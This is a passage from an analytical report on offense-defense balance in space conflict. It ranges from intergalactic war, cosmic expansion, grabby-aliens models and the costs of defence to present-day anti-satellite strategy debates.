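Millidge assumes two equally matched powers, and the anonymous critic objects that this makes the result circular. But the energy ratios don't depend on that assumption. If stopping a projectile takes a thousandth of the energy the attacker spent on it, a defender can hold out against an attacker with many times its resources. A gap in technology or readiness matters much more than a gap in resources. Millidge accepts that a young civilization with its industry clustered around fixed stars could be destroyed with much less energy than a mature one. By the estimate above, an attacker could hit every star in such a galaxy using less than a week's output.

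The assumption that no new physics will turn up is harder to defend. Millidge says the analysis no longer applies if wormholes or faster-than-light travel are possible. Readers who replied to Wiblin's version suggested that one small probe might carry the end of a wormhole across, and an army could then walk through it without needing supply lines millions of light-years long. Defenders could also use wormholes to send reinforcements quickly to wherever they were attacked. Another reader compared the analysis to early airplane inventors' expectation that planes would behave like boats. Nobody can quantify this risk, and new physics could favor either side.

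Millidge also leaves out spies, alliances and attempts to win over part of the other civilization. He expects cyberattacks to fail in the long run because encryption is much easier to use than to break.

### Who accepts the conclusion?

Wiblin agrees that, "as best as we can tell", the dynamics strongly favor the defender, provided it prepares ahead of time. He infers that war will probably waste little of the universe's resources, since whoever settles a galaxy first is likely to keep it. This is reasonable for the damage done by fighting, but it leaves out the resources lost to staying prepared. Millidge's safe civilization gives up dense cities, its stars and any fixed industry whose loss it couldn't withstand, and it may have to do so forever.

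The anonymous critic calls the headline "probably right, but for very different reasons", mainly because light spreads out, which makes both aiming and spying harder than Millidge claims. The critic's page has other errors besides the aperture. For example, it says that projectiles reveal themselves as they brake, but they never brake. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*, a post on an economics blog, quoted the passage on invasion ships in May 2026 and called the essay very interesting, but gave no verdict.

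These are a few readings of a single essay, not independent studies. Sandberg was less sure in an earlier interview, *Anders Sandberg on war in space* (2023). He thought that spreading out makes people hard to hit, because they have time to move before a missile arrives, but he called the balance at the scale of a galaxy "very unclear". Millidge agrees that the defender's advantage shrinks at shorter range. He thinks the defender would have only a slight advantage between neighboring stars or factions within one galaxy.

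## Do distance and the expansion of the universe put an end to conflict?

The expansion of the universe will eventually make war between most galaxies impossible. It will never separate the Milky Way from Andromeda, because gravity holds them together. Until the other galaxies can no longer reach one another, the distances that help a defender also slow down every attempt to settle a dispute.

### When galaxy groups lose contact

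According to Ord, the expansion of space will eventually double the distances between far-apart galaxies every 12 billion years. Light sent from Earth today will therefore take longer and longer to get from one galaxy to the next, and it will never get past the cosmic event horizon, 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) both put the horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, so light arriving from there has 2.8 times its original wavelength.

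About three of the roughly 20 billion galaxies inside the horizon become unreachable every year. A civilization that waited a billion years before setting out would lose about 20% of the 20 billion, and one that waited 10 billion years would lose about 80%.

Gravity stops this stretching within groups of galaxies. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has 55 members, including Andromeda. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, nothing that leaves the Local Group will be able to reach even the nearest neighboring groups, and other groups will lose contact with each other at about the same time. He cites two earlier calculations that gave 100 billion and 175 billion years. He calls the time before contact is lost the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation.

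Defense against other groups will therefore stop being necessary at some point, and the danger should fade well before then. In 60 billion years, a neighboring group will be over 30 times as far away as it is now, so a laser beam from there will arrive more than 1,000 times weaker. Ord estimates that ships traveling at only 2% of the speed of light will be unable to cross between groups after about 80 billion years.

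Most of the useful future may come after expansion has ended conflict between groups. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, and stored energy should support far more computing once the universe is colder. Suppose a power used a tenth of its energy for defense against other groups for 150 billion years and none afterwards. If its energy supply were steady for 10 trillion years, defense would take only 0.15% of the total. That share would be higher if the power relied on starlight, because the brightest stars burn out first, but it could never exceed a tenth.

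Defense inside a group has no such end date, and rivals there will move closer together. The Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged by the time the Local Group is alone, and the dwarf galaxies around them will have joined them by about 450 billion years from now. Millidge thought that a defender's advantage shrinks at short range, so two powers that were safe from each other in separate galaxies might be much less safe after the galaxies merge. The Virgo cluster, with about 1,000 galaxies, could hold many more rivals, all within reach of one another forever.

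These conclusions depend on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the accelerating expansion. Ord assumes its density stays constant, which fits the measurements he used, but he says other possibilities remain open. If dark energy weakened somewhat as space expanded, the results would be roughly the same. If it weakened so much that the acceleration stopped, there would be no horizon and no end date, and a civilization would eventually run into others on every side. If it grew stronger, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms.

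### Retaliation runs out first

The eventual loss of contact between groups causes a problem for deterrence. A beam fired from one group at another has to cross the gap once, but the reply then has to cross it again, so eventually an attack can still arrive when it is too late for a counterattack to get back. The farthest distance light can still cover will halve about every 12 billion years. This suggests, as an original estimate, that either of two groups could strike the other without fear of a reply during roughly the last 12 billion years before they lose contact.

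Ord calculates that nothing sent from Earth today could travel farther than 8.2 billion light-years and still return. Seven eighths of the volume reachable from Earth lies beyond that distance, so a power there could be attacked from the Milky Way but could not retaliate against it.

The attacker would have little to gain, however, because neither news nor plunder could return. Olson (2022) argues in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* that a superintelligence that wants distant resources only to serve its home galaxy would gain nothing from colonies that can never signal home. The same holds for conquests, so an attack that cannot be answered would appeal mainly to powers that care about events they will never see, or to settlers who plan to live in the place they conquer.

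### Diplomacy with a five-million-year wait

A message from the Milky Way takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and a reply takes another 2.5 million. Forethought, a research organization, noted in a 2026 newsletter that historical empires held together with delays of up to about three months. The one-way delay to Andromeda is about ten million times as long.

Delay harms defense much less than it harms diplomacy. A defender who sees weapons being built in Andromeda sees them as they were 2.5 million years ago, but the weapons can't travel faster than the light that showed them being built. If the attacker built them in the open over 100,000 years, the defender has at least 100,000 years to prepare, and can do so without anyone else's agreement. Someone who wants to object to the weapons, or offer something in return for scrapping them, has to wait 5 million years for an answer.

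At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers could cross the 100,000 light-years of a large galaxy in about a million years, so a civilization could spread from one star to a whole galaxy between sending its first message and reading the reply. A shift in power that large between two rounds of talks would meet Powell's condition for war unless the war was extremely destructive. Once both civilizations have filled their galaxies, their strength should change much more slowly, so a long wait between rounds should matter less.

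Forethought uses a trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda to show other ways such deals can fail. Andy wants as much happiness as possible, so Earl agrees to run computers that generate it, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer full of happy minds may look the same as one full of Earls, so Earl can't easily check that Andy is keeping his side. If Earl does find out that Andy has cheated, the news will have taken more than 2 million years to reach him, and Andy will have been getting what he wanted all that time. Warning Andy's other trading partners would take even longer.

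Punishment could deter cheating between galaxies if the powers involved are patient enough, although Forethought concludes that any system of intergalactic governance that relies on detecting and punishing violations is "doomed to failure". Suppose each side gains 1 unit a year from an honest trade, while a cheater gains 2 units a year until the other side's response arrives 5 million years later, ending the trade and leaving the cheater with no further gains. The cheater is ahead at first, but after 10 million years it would have gained more by staying honest. A civilization that plans for billions of years should therefore keep its word, provided that others can detect cheating and that it still wants the same things 10 million years later. Ord thinks that changes in values are a serious risk over such long periods.

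Punishing an aggressor also requires someone to volunteer, and Forethought expects nearby galaxies to mind their own business and strengthen their own defenses. Alliances have the same weakness. If an ally lives 6 million light-years from the victim, its help can't arrive until at least 12 million years after the attack, so the ally is useful only if it stationed forces there in advance. Forming blocs reduces spending on arms only if each bloc can act as one, which blocs of galaxies could not do.

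Between groups, the number of messages is also limited. Olson treats the 16.6 billion light-years that light can still travel, by his figures, as a budget. Sending a ship to a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of the speed of light uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, and each message afterwards uses up *R*. The number of messages that can pass between the colony and its home galaxy is therefore

*n* = 16.6 billion / *R* − 1/*v*.

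| Destination | Distance (light-years) | Messages before contact ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group | 6 million | 2,770 |
| IC 342 group, the nearest separate group | 11 million | 1,510 |
| Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million | about 70 |

These are one-way messages, so fewer than 1,400 exchanges are possible with the nearest outside galaxy. In game theory, a known last round can undermine cooperation in earlier ones, because both sides know that neither will have a reason to keep its promises at the end. This may not matter for a long time when a thousand exchanges remain, but it would matter for neighbors who had only a few.

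The limit also applies within a civilization. If settlers expand from one galaxy at close to the speed of light, those in seven eighths of the territory they reach will never be able to send a message home. At 26% of the speed of light, the share is half. A civilization that spreads quickly would therefore turn into many separate ones. Ord warns that until they are isolated, war or ideological trouble in one outpost could spread to the others.

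### Where civilizations would meet

The rivals discussed so far could all be descendants of humanity. The best-known model of how civilizations from different stars would divide up the universe is in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). The paper calls a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, clearly changes how its territory looks, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it.

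The argument starts from the fact that humanity has appeared early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand. If intelligent life has to pass *n* very unlikely steps, the chance that it has appeared on a planet by time *t* rises in proportion to *t*ⁿ, so most of it should appear late, around long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, after which no civilization can appear in empty space as ours did.

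The model has three inputs. The first is how often such civilizations appear, estimated by taking our own date as a typical birth date for them. The second is how fast they expand. We see no huge altered regions in our sky, which suggests that they expand at more than half the speed of light, because otherwise we would probably see some. The third is the number of hard steps, *e*, estimated from the history of the Earth. If these steps divide the Earth's habitable period of about 5.4 billion years, each gap should average 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which gives *e* ≈ 12, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which gives *e* ≈ 4. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle value and 3 to 12 as plausible.

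With these inputs, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. That is long before the era of isolation, so the two sides could stay within reach of each other for well over 100 billion years.

At the density of galaxies used in the model, such a territory would be a sphere with a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years. Even the largest would hold less than 0.1% of the galaxies inside the event horizon. If the model is right, humanity's cosmic endowment is less than a thousandth of what the horizon alone would allow, though the rest would not be wasted, because other civilizations would have it.

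### How much of a territory lies near the border?

Hanson and colleagues don't predict whether civilizations fight when they meet. They calculate each civilization's size as if it stops expanding at that point and keeps the territory it has. But a civilization that expects threats only from outside needs to worry mainly about galaxies near its border, which are a small part of a large territory.

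In a sphere with a radius of 1 billion light-years, only about 3% of the volume is within 10 million light-years (four times the distance to Andromeda) of the edge. The rest is a smaller sphere with 99% of the radius, which contains 0.99³, or about 97%, of the volume.

| Radius of the territory (light-years) | Within 10 million light-years of the edge | Within 100 million light-years of the edge |
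| --- | --- | --- |
| 230 million | 12% | 82% |
| 1 billion | 3% | 27% |
| 1.5 billion | 2% | 19% |

If a rival could seize only the outer 3% of a territory, arms spending would be about 1.5% of total wealth in the contest model where most wealth is out of reach (with two equal powers and *t* = 1). If weapons were effective across 100 million light-years and the territory was small, spending could reach 41%. Real territories would also have more border than these spheres, because they would press against neighbors on all sides. In the simulations, civilizations that start late get only the small gaps between older ones, where they are exposed almost everywhere.

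The 3% figure also assumes that the border stays where it is. An invader that takes the outer galaxies can attack the next ones from there. Suppose the two civilizations meet a billion years from now. If the invader's front advanced at an average of more than about 6.5% of the speed of light, including time spent fighting, it could reach the center of a territory 1 billion light-years in radius before cosmic expansion cut it off. Expansion alone would not save the interior, so defenders would have to stop or slow the invader. They would get little help from the center, because by Olson's formula the center and the edge of such a territory could only ever exchange about 15 messages.

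Civilizations expanding toward each other would probably have time to prepare before they met. If one starts a billion light-years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light, its light arrives roughly 110 million years before its settlers. But Ord points out that an expanding civilization could stay hidden by delaying all visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer escape the territory the civilization would eventually settle. Its neighbors would then not notice it until they collided.

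### How solid are the models?

Expansion speed affects the results most. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, halving it halves the distance between civilizations, which leaves each with an eighth as many galaxies. With a power of 6 in the *t*ⁿ rule and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the estimates puts the first meeting between about 0.5 and 2.2 billion years from now. With a power of 12 and three quarters of the speed of light, the range is about 0.2 to 0.9 billion years.

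The evidence that civilizations expand at high speed is that we see no sign of them, which counts only if settled galaxies look different from unsettled ones. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand quietly and that our observations rule out only conspicuous civilizations. Hanson and colleagues had already conceded that if the differences are subtle, current data can't settle the speed. Even conspicuous expansion could go unseen. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) found that there might be no visible civilizations beyond the Milky Way even if a substantial part of the universe was already full.

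*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) raises a deeper objection to the hard steps by questioning the assumption that life on Earth evolved independently of changes in the Sun. Conditions on the planet may have delayed creatures like us, in which case the date we appeared is little evidence of how unlikely we were. The paper presents this as a testable alternative and doesn't claim to have refuted the older model. If the alternative is right, human earliness is less puzzling, and the main reason for believing in grabby aliens is weaker.

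*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) raises a different worry, that a mostly full universe with an empty patch around us is in tension with the Cosmological Principle, the assumption that our location is not special. Hanson and colleagues would answer that observers like us can only arise in places nobody has taken yet. This is a fair reply, but it means the emptiness around us isn't strong evidence either way.

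Later models use fewer assumptions about how life evolves. Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) drops the hard steps and assumes that expanding civilizations appear at a constant rate from a chosen starting time. If they could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, only about one galaxy in a million would need to have produced one for half the universe to be full by now. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

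Kipping's model can't be used to determine how often such civilizations actually appear. All of these models also treat civilizations as more alike than they are likely to be. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), an earlier paper by Olson, lists among its limitations that it assumes uniform behavior and only roughly estimates how often civilizations appear. If the true rate is far below one in a billion galaxies, Earth's descendants could settle everything within reach without meeting anyone, and would have to defend borders only with one another.

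## What does a civilization give up to be safe from attack?

Defense can take a lot of resources even when stopping weapons takes few. In Millidge's account of war between galaxies, the defender has the advantage only if it has already rebuilt its galaxy so that no strike can do much harm. A laser beam gives no warning, so the defender can't live as it likes until it sees a threat and then scatter. It has to stay scattered for as long as anyone might attack.

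### The price of spreading out

Millidge lists what the defender gives up and what it has to pay for, but he puts no number on any of it.

| Item | Millidge's assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Dense computing centers | Giving them up is a "steep" cost, because minds in dense regions can be faster and more powerful |
| Structures around stars | The defender can build them, but must be ready to lose them |
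| Energy from the central black hole | The defender can collect it, but should send the power elsewhere, because building there stays dangerous indefinitely |
| Random movement | "Somewhat expensive" |
| Spare factories, sensors and copies of minds | Essential, with no estimate of the total |
| Tracking objects that enter the galaxy | A "relatively small" effort |
| Surviving a bombardment | A "relatively small fraction" of resources |

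In *War in space*, Wiblin calls the sensors "very affordable" and the scattered way of life "somewhat less energy efficient", also without figures. The rough estimates below, which are original to this report, suggest that the costs differ enormously.

A habitat should need very little propellant to move at random, since a change in speed of a few nanometers per second is enough to dodge a narrow beam from Andromeda. Suppose it changes its velocity by 1 centimeter per second, millions of times more than that, in a random direction every 5,000 years. Over ten billion years, these changes add up to only 20 km per second. An engine with exhaust moving at a tenth of the speed of light would use less than a thousandth of the habitat's mass as propellant.

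Taking stars apart might even increase the energy a civilization can use. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into energy over its lifetime. Fusing all the hydrogen in a star like the Sun would release about 0.5%, seven times as much, and lifting the gas out would take less than a thousandth of that energy. The defender would need fusion reactors that work well inside a habitat. Nobody has built one, but a galaxy-scale civilization presumably could.

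Giving up black holes could be a much larger loss. Matter that spirals into a black hole can release between 6% and 42% of its mass as energy, depending on how fast the hole spins, compared with 0.7% for hydrogen fusion. A defender that fused hydrogen instead of feeding it to black holes would get between an eighth and a sixtieth as much energy from each ton. Wright (2026) reports on a 2025 workshop at MIT about "Dyson Minds", huge artificial intelligences that would run on energy from the giant black holes at the centers of galaxies. Under Millidge's plan, the power plant could stay at the black hole while the minds ran elsewhere, so the defender would lose this energy only if an enemy destroyed the plant faster than the defender could rebuild it.

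How much a defender loses by giving up dense computing centers depends on how large a mind needs to be. If the defender split the matter of the Milky Way's stars into Earth-mass habitats and spread them evenly through the galaxy's disc, a signal would take about four weeks to travel from one habitat to its nearest neighbor. A signal would cross an Earth-sized computer in a twenty-fifth of a second, so a mind spread across two neighboring habitats would wait nearly 60 million times as long for signals between its parts.

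Someone who wants as many separate happy lives as possible would lose almost nothing by this. Similarly, Sandberg and his coauthors argue that slow communication does little harm to goals that separate places can pursue on their own, but a civilization that has to update everything everywhere before each step has to run very slowly.

Keeping spare factories and copies of minds seems to take little energy, because they use hardly any while idle or in storage. If each copy of a mind has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all three of three copies is one in a million. Sandberg and Armstrong showed that a system could have some chance of lasting forever if it kept adding backups at a slowly falling rate.

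### Are the most efficient structures easy targets?

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether good values could survive competition with locust-like values, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. One commenter put the chance that space favors defense over attack at about 80%, and therefore expected unchecked locusts to destroy only about 20% of the future's value. The same commenter gave what may be the best argument against this optimism, which is that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge fast enough, so a civilization would have to do without them to be safe.

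The 20% figure leaves out whatever a civilization gives up to be safe in the defense-dominant case. If safe structures got only half as much value from the same resources, the expected loss would be 60% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If they got 90% as much, it would be 28%.

If the attacker is far away, large structures may be able to dodge better than this objection implies. A star's own light can push it, so moving one may take fewer resources than Millidge suggests. A Shkladov thruster is a giant mirror that reflects part of a star's light to one side, so the star slowly drifts the other way. Sandberg and his coauthors think such mirrors could steer stars into close encounters with one another within a few million years.

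By this report's own estimate, a mirror like this could move a star like the Sun by about a fifth of a light-year in 5 million years. An attacker in Andromeda would then have to search an area more than 100 million times as large as the Dyson sphere it was targeting, and might as well sweep the whole galaxy. If the attacker were 1,000 light-years away, its information would be only 2,000 years old when its beam arrived, and the star would have moved about 320,000 km, a thousandth of the sphere's width. No amount of light would move the galaxy's central black hole, which weighs as much as 4 million Suns. Projectiles can follow a moving star, so the defender would have to intercept them.

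An easy target can also be worth building if, before anyone destroys it, it produces more energy than it took to build. Taking apart a planet the size of Mercury to make solar collectors would use as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 80 minutes. Even if the job took a thousand times as much, the collectors would produce that energy in less than two months. A defender could keep these collectors around its stars and rebuild them after each strike, as long as its people lived elsewhere with enough fuel to survive the interruption. Vulnerability is a much stronger objection to building things that are hard to replace and work best in one place, such as a very large mind or the factories that make everything else.

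### Running too fast

Safety may also require a civilization to use its resources too quickly. Robin Hanson, the economist behind the grabby-aliens model, argues this in the blog post *Unending Winter Is Coming* (2019). He compares the future to the television series *Game of Thrones*, where people fight wars when they should be saving for a winter that lasts for years, except that the universe's winter never ends.

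The reachable universe holds a finite amount of negentropy, a measure of how far matter and energy are from complete disorder, and all useful work uses some of it up. Hanson points out that working slowly usually wastes less. Pushing a ship through water twice as fast takes more energy for the same distance, and similar losses affect factories, pipes and computers.

There is a limit to how slow a computer should go, however, because cosmic rays and other disturbances keep causing errors that it has to correct. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, describe how these two costs set a best speed. The cost of each operation has a part that rises in proportion to speed, because of friction, and a part that falls in proportion to speed, because a slow machine suffers more errors per operation. If a computer runs *k* times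 faster than its best speed, a fixed stock of negentropy yields only

2*k* / (*k*² + 1)

of the work it could have done. Twice the best speed still yields 80%, ten times yields 20%, and a thousand times yields 0.2%.

Hanson worries that nobody can safely run at the most efficient speed while others might attack or steal. He compares the danger to a world where any intruder could briefly become as powerful as a thousand people, but guards needed an hour to do the same, so the intruder would be gone before they were ready. In a civilization of very slow minds, anyone who suddenly sped up would have a similar advantage, so everyone has to run fast enough to respond. Hanson guesses that our descendants might run a billion or more times faster than is efficient, and might therefore accomplish a billion times less than they could have. At a billion times the efficient speed, the formula above gives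 a loss of about a factor of 500 million, which roughly matches his guess.

He also expects occasional total wars, each of which could burn most of the resources that the fighters can reach quickly. Between wars, each side would work on reaching more resources faster, so the next war could burn more. Even if each war destroyed only a tenth of what was left, less than a tenth of the original stock would remain after 22 wars. Resources that nobody can extract quickly, perhaps including large black holes, would survive longest. A black hole would therefore be a good way to store energy, even though Millidge's lasers make it a bad place to live.

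Running only the guards fast, an obvious answer to Hanson, would help less than one might expect, because the power a machine uses rises with the square of its speed. If a millionth of the machines ran at a thousand times their best speed and the rest ran at their best speed, that millionth would use a third of all the negentropy. At Hanson's speed, a billion times the best speed, guards could make up only a billionth of a billionth of the machines without using more than a third.

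A better answer is to let most guards sleep until an alarm wakes them. Whether this works depends on how much warning they get. An intruder can't travel faster than light, however fast it thinks, so a defender whose enemies live in other galaxies might have thousands of years to wake up. A defender whose rivals live around neighboring stars might have only hours if it detected their projectiles late. One whose own members might steal would have the least warning. Hanson doesn't estimate how fast guards would need to be, and his billionfold figure is a guess, but the losses are severe even at ten times the best speed.

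### Is it worth waiting for a colder universe?

A civilization that felt safe might do even better to leave its resources alone for a very long time. Landauer's principle, a result from the physics of computing, says that erasing one bit of information and releasing the heat into surroundings at temperature *T* takes at least

*kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid erasing bits for most of its work by running its steps in a reversible way, but it still has to erase some in order to correct errors. The coldest surroundings that exist everywhere are the faint background radiation left over from the early universe, now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.6×10⁻²³ joules.

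The radiation cools as space expands, and its temperature will eventually halve about every 12 billion years. It will stop cooling at about 2.7×10⁻³⁰ degrees, because the accelerating expansion of space produces a faint radiation of its own. Sandberg and his coauthors calculate that this will happen in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, could power more computing than the whole observable universe could if it were converted today.

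In a 2016 paper, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced aliens might be invisible because they are waiting for the universe to cool, when the same energy would allow more computation. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. The full gain would be hard to get, because below about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, quantum effects rather than heat would limit how reliably a computer stores information. The universe should reach that temperature in around 270 billion years. The same energy would then allow about 300 million times as much computation as now, and they suggest that this might be a sensible time to start computing.

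Bennett and his coauthors reply that there is no reason to wait yet. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to erase a bit if the heat goes into the background radiation, but a civilization can put the heat somewhere else. It can run an engine on the temperature difference between a hot object and a cold one, use the work to erase bits, and put the waste heat into the colder object. This brings the two objects closer in temperature and uses up some negentropy, but the temperature of the background doesn't matter. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error now or in a trillion years. Waiting starts to help only when the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it.

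After that, waiting would be valuable. Suppose a store of matter at a uniform temperature starts as warm as the background, which then cools to an eighth of its original temperature. By the formula in the reply, running an engine once at the end erases 4.9 units, while running it each time the background temperature halves erases only 0.9 units in total. Even then, a civilization could for a while avoid waiting by trapping some of the background radiation in large containers and using it as a new store.

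The reply seems right on its main point, since today's universe is full of stars, gas and planets at very different temperatures. Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and his coauthors had summarized his argument fairly, but he did not thereby accept their answer. Bennett and his coauthors admit that their model ignores how thin the background radiation will become, and that this might undermine both sides' conclusions. If the reply is correct, a civilization that uses its negentropy early does not give up a 10³⁰-fold bonus, though it still loses heavily if it uses it too fast.

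### What a small risk does to a long wait

Waiting also requires that nobody takes or destroys the resources in the meantime. Sandberg and his coauthors assume the sleepers have resolved their internal conflicts and can hold their territory, and say their hypothesis fails if territory can't be protected. They suggest leaving machines running to stop invaders, young civilizations and impatient members of the sleepers' own civilization. The machines would have to act early, because in a simple model of combat the resources needed to defeat a newcomer rise with the square of the radius it has settled.

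If stored resources face a one-in-a-billion chance of loss each year, the chance of keeping them for ten billion years is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Waiting that long is therefore worthwhile only if it multiplies their value by more than about 22,000. Under the aestivation hypothesis, their value grows by a factor of only about 1.8 in that time as the universe cools.

| Chance of loss each year | Chance of keeping the resources for 10 billion years | Gain needed for waiting to pay |
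| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a billion | 0.005% | 22,000 times |
| One in 10 billion | 37% | 2.7 times |
| One in 100 billion | 90% | 1.1 times |

Waiting longer doesn't help, because the gain and the risk both compound. While the universe keeps cooling at this rate, waiting is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of loss is below about one in 17 billion. If that chance were one in a billion, a civilization that waited the full 1.4 trillion years for a gain of 10³⁰ would have about one chance in 10⁶⁰⁸ of still having anything to use.

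The energy used to guard the store counts like a yearly loss, but it is easier to keep low. If the store were all the hydrogen in the Milky Way's stars, guards could use about twice the power those stars now give off before canceling the gain from waiting. The yearly chance that the guards fail or turn on their owners is harder to reduce to one in 17 billion.

Risk would also matter if Bennett and his coauthors are right, because using resources slowly leaves most of them in storage for a long time. Suppose an owner's most efficient pace would use up its stock evenly over 100 billion years. At that pace, with a one-in-a-billion chance each year of losing whatever remains, it would expect to use only about 1% of the stock. By an original calculation with the speed formula above, it would do best to run at about 13 times the efficient pace, and would then expect to accomplish about 9% of what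 a perfectly safe owner could. If the yearly risk were one in a trillion, it could keep to the efficient pace and expect to lose only about 5% of the stock.

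## Is the first scramble for space the most dangerous period?

The danger of attack would probably be greatest in the first centuries of settlement. Rivals would live around the same star or neighboring ones and have few places to retreat to. They would also be competing for almost everything that anyone will ever own.

### Why short distances help the attacker

In a war between galaxies, defenders survive by moving after the attacker last saw them. Millidge concedes that this works less well between neighboring solar systems or rival factions in one galaxy, because the attacker's information is only years or centuries old. He calls offense and defense in these cases "much more finely balanced". He also thinks projectiles might be harder to stop amid the clutter inside a galaxy than at its edge.

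The table compares an attack from Andromeda with one from a star 10 light-years away, using original estimates.

| | From Andromeda | From 10 light-years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of the attacker's information when its beam arrives | 5 million years | 20 years |
| How far a habitat drifts in that time after a velocity change of 1 cm per second | 1.6 billion km | 6,300 km |
| Width of the laser array needed for a 300 km spot | 96 million km | 400 km |
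| Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed, if seen at launch | 280,000 years | 13 months |

Suppose the nearby attacker commands the whole output of a star like the Sun and knows where each habitat was 20 years ago. A habitat that has since changed its velocity by 1 centimeter per second is somewhere in a disc about as wide as the Earth. In about a thousandth of a second, the star puts out enough energy to boil away a layer of ice a meter thick across that whole disc. The attacker could do this to a million such habitats in 17 minutes.

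A habitat that changed its velocity by 1 kilometer per second every 20 years would be much safer, because covering every place it might be would take almost four months of the star's energy output. With an exhaust speed of a tenth of the speed of light, its engine would use less than 0.2% of the habitat's mass as propellant over a thousand years, but about 80% over a million years. Settlers could therefore dodge a neighbor's attacks during a war but could not keep doing so forever. This fits Millidge's view that defenders keep a small advantage at short range if they scatter and keep moving.

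A planet can't dodge an attack. A rival with the energy output of a star like the Sun could break up the Earth in about a week and would kill everyone on the surface much sooner. Millidge says humanity will stay extremely vulnerable even after it has settled several planets and is building its first Dyson sphere. He wants a sensible fraction of civilization to move into free-flying habitats, far from any obvious orbit, as a backup.

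### The argument over satellites

Earth orbit is the only part of space where states already have weapons, and most strategists think attackers have the advantage there. A satellite follows a predictable path, and every kilogram of protection leaves less capacity for its payload. Military satellites can also take nearly a decade to design, so a weapon built to destroy one will usually be newer than its target.

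In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (2020), Townsend, a US Army officer, accepts that offense has the advantage against a single satellite but calls the general belief in offense dominance a misperception. Townsend argues that armies depend on space for information, which can be rerouted. If an enemy jams a signal, the user can switch to another frequency or satellite within moments.

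He therefore judges the balance separately for satellites, constellations and countries. The attacker has a strong advantage against a single satellite. The two sides are roughly even when the target is a constellation (a group of satellites that do the same job), and a large constellation can favor the defender. A country's ability to use space is slightly easier to protect than to destroy, as long as the country can buy services from neutral companies. The exceptions are the few satellites that watch for missile launches, which nothing can yet replace.

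Townsend thinks the mistaken belief that attack is easy is dangerous. States that hold it rule out ways of reassuring each other and build weapons instead, which gives their rivals a reason to do the same.

In *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), US Space Force major Brian Goodman defends the common view by comparing the cost of satellites with the cost of attacking them. The newest GPS navigation satellites cost about $497 million each, so the 24 that the system needs would cost $11.9 billion. Researchers have blocked a drone's GPS reception at close range with a $420 radio. In 2008 the United States shot down one of its own satellites, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, in an operation that cost between $40 million and $60 million. Goodman puts the cost ratio at four to one in the attacker's favor and calls that conservative. He adds that cheaper launches and refueling in orbit will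 make weapons more mobile, while better tracking will make satellites harder to hide.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. The radio affected one drone but not the satellites. Goodman also compares the cost of the missile with the price of the satellite, but the offense-defense balance depends on the cost of protecting the satellite or replacing its service. If a $50 million missile destroys a $500 million satellite, the defender loses ten times what the attacker spent. But if it destroys one of a thousand small satellites worth $1 million each, the attacker has spent 50 times what the defender lost.

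Goodman says technical limits prevent the Space Force from moving all its missions to large groups of small satellites. If so, some valuable targets will remain easy to destroy. His disagreement with Townsend is partly about definitions, since Goodman calls any setting "offense dominant" if attack is easier than usual, even if defense is still easier than attack.

Kleitz's *In Defense of Space Offense* (*Space and Defense*, 2025) supports Goodman with arguments from classical military theory. Defenders on Earth can hide, build fortifications and stay close to their supplies. Kleitz argues that space is too transparent and too remote for defenders to have these advantages, so the best defense is an immediate counterattack. This could tempt each side to strike first in a crisis, though Kleitz thinks deterrence and arms control could still prevent war.

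Of the 13 countries in the Secure World Foundation's latest survey, only the United States, Russia, China and India have carried out destructive anti-satellite tests, but nearly all can jam signals to some degree. Victoria Samson of the foundation summarized the survey at *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), an event held in May by CSIS, a Washington think tank. She also said that two Chinese satellites appeared to have carried out refueling in high orbit repeatedly in 2025, apparently for the first time anywhere. Refueling could help both attackers and defenders, because a weapon could chase more targets and a target could dodge more often. Clayton Swope of CSIS said that outsiders often can't tell whether a new satellite is a weapon or an experiment.

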